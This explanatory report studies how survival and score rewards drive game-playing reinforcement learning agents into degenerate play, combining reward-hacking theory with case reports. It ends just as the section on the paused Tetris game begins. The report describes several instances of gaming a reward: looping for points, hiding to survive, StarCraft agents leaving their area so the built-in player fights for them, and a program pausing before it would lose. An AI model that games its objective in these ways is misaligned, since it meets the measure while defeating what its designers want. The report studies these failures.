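# Survival and Score Rewards That Produce Degenerate Play in Video Games

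## How a game-playing agent is given an objective, and what counts as degenerate play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Video games have been a standard testing ground for it since the early 2010s because they cost little to run, often run faster than real time, and mostly keep a score already. A researcher who wants a program to play a game well will therefore often reward it for scoring points or staying alive. Some programs trained this way came to play better than any human. Others ended up pausing the game, hiding in a corner, or driving in circles past the same few targets, which researchers often call degenerate play. In many cases the learning worked as it should, and the program behaved this way because doing so earned more reward than playing the game as its makers intended.

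### The basic terms, in one small game

A simple platform game shows the vocabulary at work. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built one in which a figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders on the way and keeping clear of spikes and an angry pink creature. The program that chooses the actions, here presses of the arrow keys, is the agent. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and the rule may include chance. One run of the game, from the start to the door, a death or a time limit, is an episode. At every step the agent receives a reward, which in this game is 1 on reaching the door with the key and 0 the rest of the time. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later ones usually counting for less:

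G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the return, and one 1,000 steps away adds about 0.00004. Training gradually adjusts the policy to raise the average return, which is its only measure of good play.

Changing the reward gives the agent a different problem, even if the ladders and spikes stay where they are. The designer could scatter coins over the platforms and set the reward equal to the change in the points total, which is a score reward. A survival reward instead gives the agent 1 for every step it stays alive, or subtracts 1 when it dies. Under a survival reward, the figure can do no better than to stand on the first ledge until time runs out, provided no enemy can reach it there. If the agent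 earns a reward for every step it stays alive, going through the door is a mistake because it ends the episode.

The score reward became the convention with the Arcade Learning Environment, a software framework that turned dozens of games for the 1977 Atari 2600 console into ready-made learning problems. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) typically defines the reward as the change in score from one frame to the next. The paper's experiments ended each episode after five minutes of play if the game was not already over.

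In these games, an agent rewarded only for points also has a reason to stay alive, because death stops the flow of points. The strength of that reason depends partly on when a training episode ends. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some researchers ended the episode when the first was lost. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) acknowledged that agents find it hard to learn what losing a life means without this rule, but still recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, because this builds in less knowledge of particular games. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) cautioned that learning "just" not to die may not lead to the best choice of actions.

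### Why points and time alive stand in for the real aim

If an agent is rewarded only for finishing and starts out pressing keys at random, it may never finish. Every episode then returns zero, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Dubey and colleagues encountered this problem in an even easier game, in which a robot climbs past a few obstacles to a princess. With a reward only at the end, the standard learning methods of 2018 were too slow to finish the game. A method that also rewarded the agent for curiosity, meaning for reaching situations it could not yet predict, finished it after about 4 million inputs.

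Learning methods have improved a good deal since then, but rewarding only a win still fails in hard games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising behaviour, describes victory in the dungeon game NetHack as easy to detect but far too rare to train on, so agents commonly train on the game's score. Points arrive early and often, and software can read them directly from the game. Survival time is even easier to measure, since the program only has to count. Score and survival time are both proxy objectives, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer wants.

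Designers usually have a decent reason for picking a particular proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. If the base policy is ordinary human play, score and survival often meet this definition. People who do well in a race tend to collect points along the way, and people who live long in a dungeon tend to get deeper into it. Training, however, searches beyond ordinary play for policies with a higher return, and nothing guarantees that the correlation holds among policies nobody had tried. When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after work that Goodhart published in 1975.

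Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Specification gaming is another name for the same thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea an exact form. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

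Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers what the designer cares about. In the platform game, for example, suppose an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the proxy gives 1 for every step alive, and there is no discounting. One policy stands on the first ledge for the whole episode. Another goes for the key, dies half the time and reaches the door the other half, and its episodes last 200 steps on average. Standing still earns 1,000 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward, while going for the key earns an average of 200 under the proxy and 0.5 under the true reward.

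Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions randomly, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. For a hackable pair, some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other, but training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative.

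### What people bring to a game

Scores have worked for human players since the arcades, even though they are unreliable objectives for agents. Dharna and colleagues point out that designers refine many games over years so that balance, feedback and scoring guide people towards skill, and that a game which teaches people in this way does not necessarily give a program an effective signal. Human players already have aims before they score any points, such as seeing what is behind the next hill, reaching the end or beating a sibling. The score only has to guide them a little, whereas it is the agent's only objective.

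In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter, a small game in the style of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. The players explored even though they had no stated goal or visible score. Adults did better on all five of the study's measures of exploration than agents trained for a million steps on two intrinsic rewards (rewards, such as those for novelty, that are computed from the agent's own experience). This gives some idea of how much people bring to a game, but the comparison cannot separate curiosity from knowledge, because the adults already knew about trees, stone and hunger and the agents did not.

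Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a new game. People finished the original platform game in 1.8 minutes on average, with 3.3 deaths. When the researchers repainted the screen so that nothing looked like what it was, the average rose to 20 minutes and 40 deaths, although the rules and the reward were the same. People had even inferred the goal from the picture. Nobody told them to fetch the key first, but nearly all of them did. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 reached the key before the door. A learning agent, tested on an easier game, needed about 4 million inputs whether the pictures were familiar or not. So an incomplete objective may be good enough for a person, who fills in the rest from the screen and from habit, but poor for a program that starts with no prior knowledge.

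### Stalling, point farming and two things that resemble them

Degenerate play does well on the objective but leaves out most of what the game offers. One form is stalling, which means prolonging an episode without trying to progress, by pausing, waiting, hiding or fleeing. In the best-known case, a program paused Tetris just before it would have lost. The other form is point farming, which means repeatedly collecting points from one source instead of progressing. In one boat-racing game, the agent's boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and did not finish the race.

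Whether either of these is a fault depends on what the game is for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it does not matter whether the agent got its score through a loophole. Finding one is even a good sign, because the algorithm achieved the objective it was given. The same loophole becomes a problem when someone wants the agent to finish the race. The fault is then in the objective, and Krakovna and colleagues state that the learning algorithm need not be flawed.

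Breaking the game through a software fault is a different matter, although the line is blurry. Dharna and colleagues report a case from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which researchers were training agents to fight small battles. The agents' rewards rose because they had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them. The researchers repaired the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues file the case under weaknesses of the environment. If the researchers had added a penalty instead, it would have gone under faulty rewards. A better test than how a case was fixed is whether the behaviour would still earn reward in a game that worked exactly as its programmers intended. Pausing would, since the pause button is meant to stop the game, but running out of the battle area so that the built-in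 player takes over would not.

Incompetence is harder to rule out. An agent that walks into a wall for ten minutes may appear to be stalling when it has never found the door. Comparing returns under the agent's own reward can separate the two, because degenerate play earns more than the sensible alternatives and incompetent play earns less. Skalse and colleagues warn that some reported examples of reward hacking are not the best policy even under the proxy reward, because training often settles on a mediocre one.

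The Atari game Tennis falls in between. Bellemare and colleagues limited episode length partly because an agent can prolong a game of Tennis indefinitely by refusing to serve. They also found that always doing nothing scored better than their trained agents in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape. Doing nothing avoids the points an agent loses by playing badly. A good player would win points, however, so refusing to serve is the best course only for an agent that cannot yet play tennis. Those results date from 2012, and by 2015 agents built on deep neural networks matched or outperformed a human tester in many Atari games.

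Krakovna and colleagues argue that when the objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer wanted. Some degenerate play therefore appears only once an agent is skilled, whereas some stalling happens because an agent isn't skilled enough to play better. Knowing only that an agent stalled is not enough to tell which of the two occurred.

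### Open-ended play needs a stated criterion

In a race, the circling boat can be judged by whether it crosses the finish line. Many games have no standard that clear. Open-ended play is play in a game with many possible aims and no single finishing condition by which to judge it. Minecraft is the clearest example. Players dig, build, farm, fight and wander in a world of blocks, and they still have more to do after finishing any one of these.

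NetHack is a less obvious example because it has a definite goal, which *Dungeons and Data* (2022) describes as descending through the dungeon, fetching an amulet and coming back up. But winning can take a person years, and *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) describes games of this family as centred on exploration, managing resources and continuously discovering creatures and rules. Most of what people enjoy in NetHack therefore happens in games they lose, and a reward only for winning would give that play no value. *Craftax* (2024) uses the related term "open-ended learning" differently, for problems and algorithms in which learning continues perpetually and without guidance.

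With no finishing line, calling somebody's play poor takes a criterion, and one laid down before looking at the play. An agent that spends an hour fishing in Minecraft may be farming a reward, or it may just be fishing. The variety of actions, the areas reached and the goals completed are natural candidates. Lidayan and colleagues worked out a usable set for Crafter, whose achievements form a tree in which some open the way to others:

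- the average share of achievements reached in an episode;
- the share reached at least once over all episodes;
- breadth, or how much of the tree a player has covered working down level by level, with nothing counted beyond the first incomplete level;
- depth, or how far down the tree the deepest achievement lies;
- the average share of the map visited in an episode.

An agent that stalls does badly on all of these. An agent that farms does little better, because repeating an achievement doesn't increase the count of different achievements.

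The measures need not agree. Breadth and depth rose together among the children, with a correlation of 0.51, but there was no significant correlation among the adults. Lidayan and colleagues attribute this to style, since some proficient players build on what they have and others look for something new. A single measure would have underrated some good players. One agent in the study trained on a reward fitted to Crafter's own structure, and it was comparable to the adults on achievements per episode. Because that measure is the closest to the agent's reward, the result is weaker evidence of rich play than a good result on a measure it never trained on.

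The evidence on survival and score rewards comes in several kinds that differ in strength. Theory can establish that waiting or circling is the best policy under a given reward, but not that any agent would learn it. A case report shows that one agent did. Training experiments add measurements and repeated runs, and competitions and benchmarks give some idea of how common the behaviour is. Identifying a cause requires a comparison that changes one thing, such as the clock or the reward, and holds the rest fixed. Language models receive their objective in words and have been trained on a great deal of writing about games, so experiments with them test whether the same holds for agents that start with prior knowledge.

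## Theory: when waiting or circling earns the most reward

Whether an agent does better by hiding or by playing depends mainly on its reward at each step, its chance of dying and how heavily it discounts future rewards. In simple cases, comparing the two takes a few lines of algebra. The results are about the best policy under a given reward, meaning the one with the highest average return.

### Hiding under a survival reward

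Take an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive, in a game with no time limit, and suppose there is a spot where nothing can hurt it. Waiting there forever returns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

If the agent leaves the spot and plays, it runs a risk p of dying at each step. It is still alive after t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so later rewards shrink by a factor of γ(1 − p) per step instead of γ. Playing therefore returns

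1/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

which is less than waiting returns for any p above zero. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, waiting is worth 100 and playing about 50. If survival is all that pays, even a tiny risk is enough to make hiding the better choice.

Playing can win only if it earns something extra, such as points. Call the extra reward x per step. Playing then returns (1 + x)/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and this exceeds 1/(1 − γ) when

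x > γp/(1 − γ).

With the same numbers, x has to exceed 0.99, so a 1% risk of death per step is worth taking only if play adds about as much reward as staying alive does. This is because γ/(1 − γ), here 99, is the present value of all future survival rewards, and each step of play has probability p of losing them.

The threshold rises steeply with the discount factor. An extra reward of 0.09 is enough at γ = 0.9, but 9.99 is needed at γ = 0.999. Raising the discount factor so that the agent plans further ahead therefore also makes hiding more attractive. The threshold is also proportional to the survival reward, so giving 5 per step instead of 1 makes it five times as high.

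A penalty for dying is the other common survival reward. If the agent earns nothing for staying alive but loses D when it dies, waiting is worth 0 and playing is better when x > pD. With D = 1 and p = 0.01, x only has to exceed 0.01. This penalty is far milder than a reward of 1 per step, but only because of the scale. A reward of 1 per step ranks policies exactly as a death penalty of γ/(1 − γ) would, so at γ = 0.99 a designer who adds 1 per step as gentle encouragement has in effect set a death penalty of 99.

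All of this depends on there being a safe spot. If waiting carries its own risk q per step, playing wins when

x > γ(p − q)/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

When waiting is more dangerous than playing, the right-hand side is negative, and playing is the better choice even without any extra reward. Hunger, pursuing enemies and rising water all have this effect, so a survival reward can produce active play in a game where the agent has no safe place to wait.

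### Circling under a score reward

Suppose a lap past some targets takes k steps and pays R points, with the first payment at once. Circling forever returns

R + γᵏR + γ²ᵏR + … = R/(1 − γᵏ).

Going to the finish instead takes T steps and pays a bonus B, which is worth γᵀB at the start. Finishing is the better choice when

B > R/(γᵀ(1 − γᵏ)).

Suppose a lap pays 3 points every 50 steps, the finish is 1,000 steps away, and γ = 0.999. Circling indefinitely has a discounted value of about 61, so the finishing bonus must exceed about 167 to make finishing worth more. A designer might well set the bonus too low, at 100 for example, because circling brings in only 60 points in the 1,000 steps it takes to finish. That comparison omits the points the agent could earn by circling after those 1,000 steps, and it ignores discounting, which reduces the value of a 100-point bonus to about 37 at the start.

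No discount factor makes a bonus of 150 worth more than the loop. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing, so the bonus would have to exceed about 176,000. At γ = 0.9999, the bonus keeps most of its value, but so do hundreds of future laps, and the bonus needed is about 665. The required bonus is smallest very close to γ = 0.999, where it is still more than 150.

Changes to the game can help more. Points placed along the route make finishing more rewarding. If targets do not reappear after the agent hits them, the lap earns 3 points only once.

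### When every step costs something

Designers who want an agent to hurry often subtract a little reward at each step. This removes the reason to wait, but it can make dying early the best choice because death ends the penalties. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, an exit lies 100 steps away, a pit lies 5 steps away, and γ = 0.99. The discounted penalties total about 63 for walking to the exit and about 5 for jumping into the pit. The pit is the better choice unless the exit gives a bonus of more than about 160 or dying carries its own penalty.

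*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and always maximises expected reward. The agent avoids certain death if rewards are bounded and never negative, and seeks death if they are all negative. This is because death counts as zero reward from then on, which is worse than a future of positive rewards but better than one of negative rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a game that never ends. If an episode can end early, however, a positive constant rewards longer episodes and a negative one penalises them.

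*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a very simple case. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The agent should keep moving if every reward is 1, and end the episode if every reward is −1.

The same incentive affects agents that learn their reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that when the learned rewards were always positive, agents failed the task in every environment and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, they were shorter but agents succeeded less often.

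### Bonuses that no loop can exploit

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, can accidentally create loops. Ng, Harada and Russell addressed this problem in 1999 with two examples. In one, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). In the other, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

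Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, illustrates the cycling problem with a row of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, moving on from the last position reaches a goal worth 100, and rewards are not discounted. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Each round trip then earns 1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the goal is worth.

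The remedy is to charge for moving away what the agent earned for moving closer. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how near the goal is. Moving from s to s′ then adds the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, the same as before the designer added any extra reward.

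To see why this works in general, add up the shaping rewards along a path. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so does every later pair, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

after T steps. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent took. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Circling forever gives the same total, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and a loop therefore has no advantage over any other course.

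Forbes and colleagues explain that without the condition about endings, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. Since the agent can influence where it ends up, it can then earn reward by finishing in a state with a high potential. Grześ (2017) dealt with this by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

Other kinds of bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but Parr (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

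Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the difference on two small navigation tasks where an agent had to find the one gap in a wall or in a line of lava. One version of the reward function rewarded every move that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal and did not penalize moving away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares took six actions, including the turns, and earned about 0.118. By the lap formula, with γ = 0.99, that loop is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. When the reward function used the same distance in the potential formula, only 3 of 20 runs failed to learn.

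A score reward is the change in a running total, as it would be with a potential. A game's score is not a potential, though, because the total does not go back down when the agent returns to where it was. After a lap, the boat is in the same place with more points. To cancel these points, the designer would have to take them all back at the end of the episode, and then the score would no longer separate good play from bad.

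Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn faster without changing which policy is best under the original reward. This is useful when the original reward is already correct, such as one for finishing a race, but open-ended play often has no such reward. If the agent is rewarded for survival time instead, hiding is the best policy, and it remains the best after shaping.

### How a time limit changes the best policy

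The derivations so far let the agent wait or circle forever, but most training episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for stopping. The time limit may be part of the task, as in a game with a countdown, or the task may have no time limit and the researcher may cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. The best policy can differ between the two cases.

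Pardo and colleagues' smallest example of a real deadline has two states. In the starting state, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping lands it in a trap, where it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best policy is to stay put until the final step and then jump, but an agent that cannot observe the time left cannot tell when that is. They therefore recommend letting the agent observe the remaining time.

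A deadline can also make waiting the best policy when it otherwise would not be. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid can reach a goal worth 50 or one worth 20. Each move subtracts 1 from its reward, and standing still subtracts nothing. With only three steps per episode, the best policy is to go for a goal if one is within reach and otherwise to stand still, since moving would only lower the reward. Without the deadline, the best policy is to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere.

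With a real deadline, the survival agent has less to lose as the end approaches. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, the extra reward needed to justify playing falls from 0.99 to about 0.1 when ten steps remain. The best policy may then be to hide for most of the episode and take risks at the end.

The racing example changes in a similar way. Suppose the episode lasts 2,000 steps and there is no discounting. Circling throughout earns 120 points. Circling for 1,000 steps and then heading for the finish earns 60 points plus the bonus. Any bonus above 60 therefore makes finishing worthwhile, but the agent does best by heading for the finish as late as it can. Heading there straight away is never best, because the agent gives up the 60 points it could have earned by circling first.

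When the time limit is only a training device, its effect depends on how the learning algorithm treats the cut-off. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted estimated value of the following state, a step known as bootstrapping. After a death or a victory, no state follows, so the algorithm correctly leaves out the second term. Pardo and colleagues found that it is a common mistake to leave the term out at an artificial cut-off too, because the agent then learns as if no further reward were possible. They recommend keeping the term in that case.

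That correction raises the estimated value of hiding under a survival reward. With γ = 0.99 and training episodes of 50 steps, safe waiting is worth about 39.5 at the start of an episode if the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real end, and 100 if it bootstraps correctly. So a researcher who fixes the handling of time limits may see more stalling, even though the algorithm now solves the intended problem more accurately.

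### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers rewards in general, not only those that lead to hiding or circling, and it applies to some smaller sets of policies as well as the set of all policies. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if they all earn the same return, and two rewards are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. If a set of policies contains an open subset, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy whose action probabilities differ by a small enough amount.

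The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum. Each term is the number of times the policy takes an action in a state, with later visits discounted, multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A policy can be pictured as a point in the space of these visit counts and a reward as a direction in that space, so that the return measures how far the point lies along that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set always has room for that step.

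The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It assumes nothing about how the game works. It still applies if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, on the grounds that a good learner will ignore the rest, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return contain an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take one particular action with at least some fixed probability below 1, also contains an open set.

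The result is different for finite sets of policies, which include the set of all fully deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward and any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe in their sense, since no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic alone is not safe, because cleaning the attic would then score higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

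The finite result shows that some safe proxy exists, but not that score or survival time is one. The platform game from the previous section shows that survival time can fail, since a deterministic agent could follow either the policy of standing on the ledge or the policy of going for the key.

Some infinite sets of policies fall between these cases because they contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable pair and one that does not, and they describe their account of such sets as incomplete. A neural network usually has far fewer adjustable numbers than a video game has states, so it cannot change its behaviour in each state independently, and the policies it can represent contain no open set. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to most of the agents discussed in this report, but this does not mean that they are safe.

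Some researchers prefer a definition based more closely on what training would produce. *Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy under which the two rewards correlate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If the base policy is ordinary human play, and survival time correlates with progress under it, survival time is still a hackable proxy in the platform game, because people finish the game and the agent hiding on the ledge never does.

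### Best policy or stuck learner

An agent that stands still may have found the best policy, or its learning may have stalled before it found a better one. The hiding condition shows how learning can stall. Suppose survival gives a reward of 1 per step, playing adds 0.5 per step, and γ = 0.99. A skilled player with a 0.1% risk of dying per step needs only about 0.1 extra per step to make playing better than hiding, so it should play. A beginner with a 10% risk needs 9.9, so it should hide. A learning agent starts as a beginner, and if it retreats to safety before it has learned to avoid enemies, it stops getting the practice that would have made playing worthwhile.

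Survival bonuses in walking tasks are a probable case. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for keeping a simulated walker from falling over. The bonus of 1 worked much better than the others. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with too large a bonus it stood still. The paper describes both as local minima, meaning solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist. That description fits the rewards, since a walker that moves without falling earns both the full bonus and the reward for moving.

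*Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* (2020) points out that judging a reward by the policy it produces cannot distinguish a bad reward from a failure to optimise it. A better check is to compare the passive agent's return with the return from a competent game, scoring both with the agent's own reward, discount factor and time limit. The competent game can come from a person, a script or another training run. Even if the passive agent scores higher, some third policy might still beat both.

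Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents seem to have looped because they failed to learn a better policy. In the lava task with no shaping, the only reward was for reaching the goal. Early in training, 61% of episodes ended in lava. Later, when the researchers made the agents always take their most probable action, the agents never died, but 38% of episodes ran out of time, all of them in loops. Looping earned nothing and reaching the goal earned close to 1, so looping cannot have been the best policy. The researchers concluded that the agents had failed to find the gap in the lava.

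Repeating the training with different random starting conditions can also show whether passive runs are stuck in a worse strategy. They are if other runs learn to play and earn more under the same reward. Researchers can also continue training from a competent policy. If the agent goes back to hiding while its return rises, hiding earns more reward. If its return falls as it does so, that suggests unstable learning.

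A researcher can also change the part of the reward that seems to be causing the trouble. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this after 3 of 10 runs with a properly shaped reward got stuck in loops. Their agents saw only a small area around them, and the potential followed the shortest route to the goal. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more total undiscounted reward than successful ones (2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14), which seemed to explain the loops. The researchers then shifted the potential by a constant so that standing still brought a small penalty instead of a small reward. Two of 10 runs still failed, and the researchers left the cause open. Training logs often show undiscounted totals, which can be misleading. These agents were trained on discounted return, and by that measure reaching the goal was still the better policy.

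Pardo and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity in a simulated one-legged hopper that earned a bonus for staying alive. When trained without discounting and unable to see the time remaining, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. Under the same reward, an agent that could see the time remaining learned to hop forward and to throw itself ahead just before time ran out. Staying in place was therefore most likely a failure of learning, although the behaviour alone would look like a clear case of reward hacking.

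### Whether a learner finds the loop

The formulas compare policies that are already known, but a learning agent has to come across a loop before it can prefer it. The loop's value does not determine how likely the agent is to find it. Random play may reach a rewarded target a few steps from the start within seconds, while an agent may go through all of training without finding a loop that needs twenty precise moves. The finish line is usually even harder to find. An agent may therefore settle into a loop that earns less than finishing, or miss one that earns far more.

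Two rewards with the same best policy can also lead to very different behaviour during training. In the lava task, stepping into lava ended the episode, which gave a one-off shaping reward under the rule for endings. Halfway to the goal, this reward was about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The advantage cancels out over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy. But when agents had the larger of the two fields of view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

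Skalse and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Good play under a survival or score reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound. The agent may not have found the loop yet, and Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better learning algorithm might find it.

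## Two case reports: the paused Tetris game and the circling boat

The two best-known cases of degenerate play are a program that paused Tetris just before losing (2013) and a boat that circled in a lagoon instead of finishing its race (2016). The boat was steered by a learning agent that exploited its reward. The Tetris program did not learn from rewards, and its objective was neither the score nor survival, although popular accounts tend to present it as the same kind of agent.

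### How a recording became an objective

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an attempt to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home console. Murphy presented it on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a satirical computer science conference, but assured readers that the work was real. His first program, Learnfun, infers what counts as winning from a short recording of a person playing. The second, Playfun, then searches for button presses that make further progress by that measure.

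This is possible because the console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and its games usually keep important facts in fixed places. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and a third the level within that world. Learnfun receives the contents of all 2,048 bytes about 60 times a second. It doesn't use the picture or the sound, and it has no information about what any byte means. Murphy assumed that winning always makes some number go up.

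A single byte is often not enough. The levels of Super Mario Bros. run from 1-1 to 1-4 and continue with 2-1, so the level byte drops from 4 to 1 just as the player reaches a new world. Murphy's solution was to compare several bytes in order of importance, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Under the ordering (world, level), a state ranks higher if its world is higher, or if the worlds are equal and its level is higher. This gives

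(1, 1) < (1, 2) < (1, 3) < (1, 4) < (2, 1),

which rises all the way through the game. The reverse ordering, (level, world), does not work, because it falls from (4, 1) to (1, 2) when the player enters World 2.

Learnfun finds such orderings by building a list of bytes. The list starts empty, so all the frames tie. The program then looks for bytes whose value never falls, and rises at least once, between neighbouring frames that are still tied. It picks one at random, adds it to the end of the list and repeats until no byte qualifies. In the example, the level byte does not qualify at first because it drops from 4 to 1, but the world byte does. Once the world byte is on the list, the frames on either side of that drop no longer tie, so the level byte qualifies too.

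A single ordering is unreliable, partly because the choice of bytes is random and partly because even good play involves setbacks, such as walking back to get around an obstacle. Learnfun therefore makes 50 orderings from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart. It then weights each ordering by how much it rises over the whole recording. It sorts the distinct values the ordering took and gives each a fraction based on its place in the list. The weight is the fraction at the last frame minus the fraction at the first, or zero if the result is negative.

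Over the five states above, the (world, level) ordering goes from 0/5 to 4/5 and gets a weight of 0.8. An ordering that uses only the level, learned from a stretch within World 1, takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, so its weight is zero because it ends at the value where it began.

This procedure cannot distinguish progress from anything else that increases. Many games count the frames since they started, and such a counter rises more steadily than any score. Games also store their position in the soundtrack, which Murphy calls the music cursor. Both can end up in highly weighted orderings, and the orderings for Tetris appear to have included frame counters.

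### How the program chose its moves

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. The emulator can save the exact state of the game and return to it, so playfun can try a sequence of button presses, look at the result and go back. The controller has eight buttons and therefore 256 combinations per frame, too many to search exhaustively for more than a few frames. Murphy cut the human recording into ten-frame snippets and had playfun build its sequences mostly from these, choosing common snippets more often.

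The program keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or up to about 13 seconds. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. It tries each candidate in the emulator, plays out all 40 futures from there, and compares the memory at the end of each with the memory now.
3. It gives a candidate credit for the futures in which the orderings rise, and commits to the candidate with the most credit.
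4. It discards some of the worst futures, replaces others with altered copies of the best one, and extends those that have become too short.

Each round requires up to 1,600 simulated futures and produces a sixth of a second of play. On Murphy's computer, 16 seconds of play took about an hour.

Bad futures do not count against a candidate in step 3. Murphy reasoned that the program controls its own button presses, so it can avoid a bad future when a better one is available. This means a state can look attractive because of a few safe futures, even if all the others end in disaster.

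Murphy noticed that doing nothing usually improves some orderings slightly, because frame counters and the music cursor keep advancing. This caused problems during development, well before Tetris. The snippet for pressing no buttons sometimes gained so much weight that all the futures consisted of waiting. To prevent this, he limited the weights and kept some futures completely random.

### The pause

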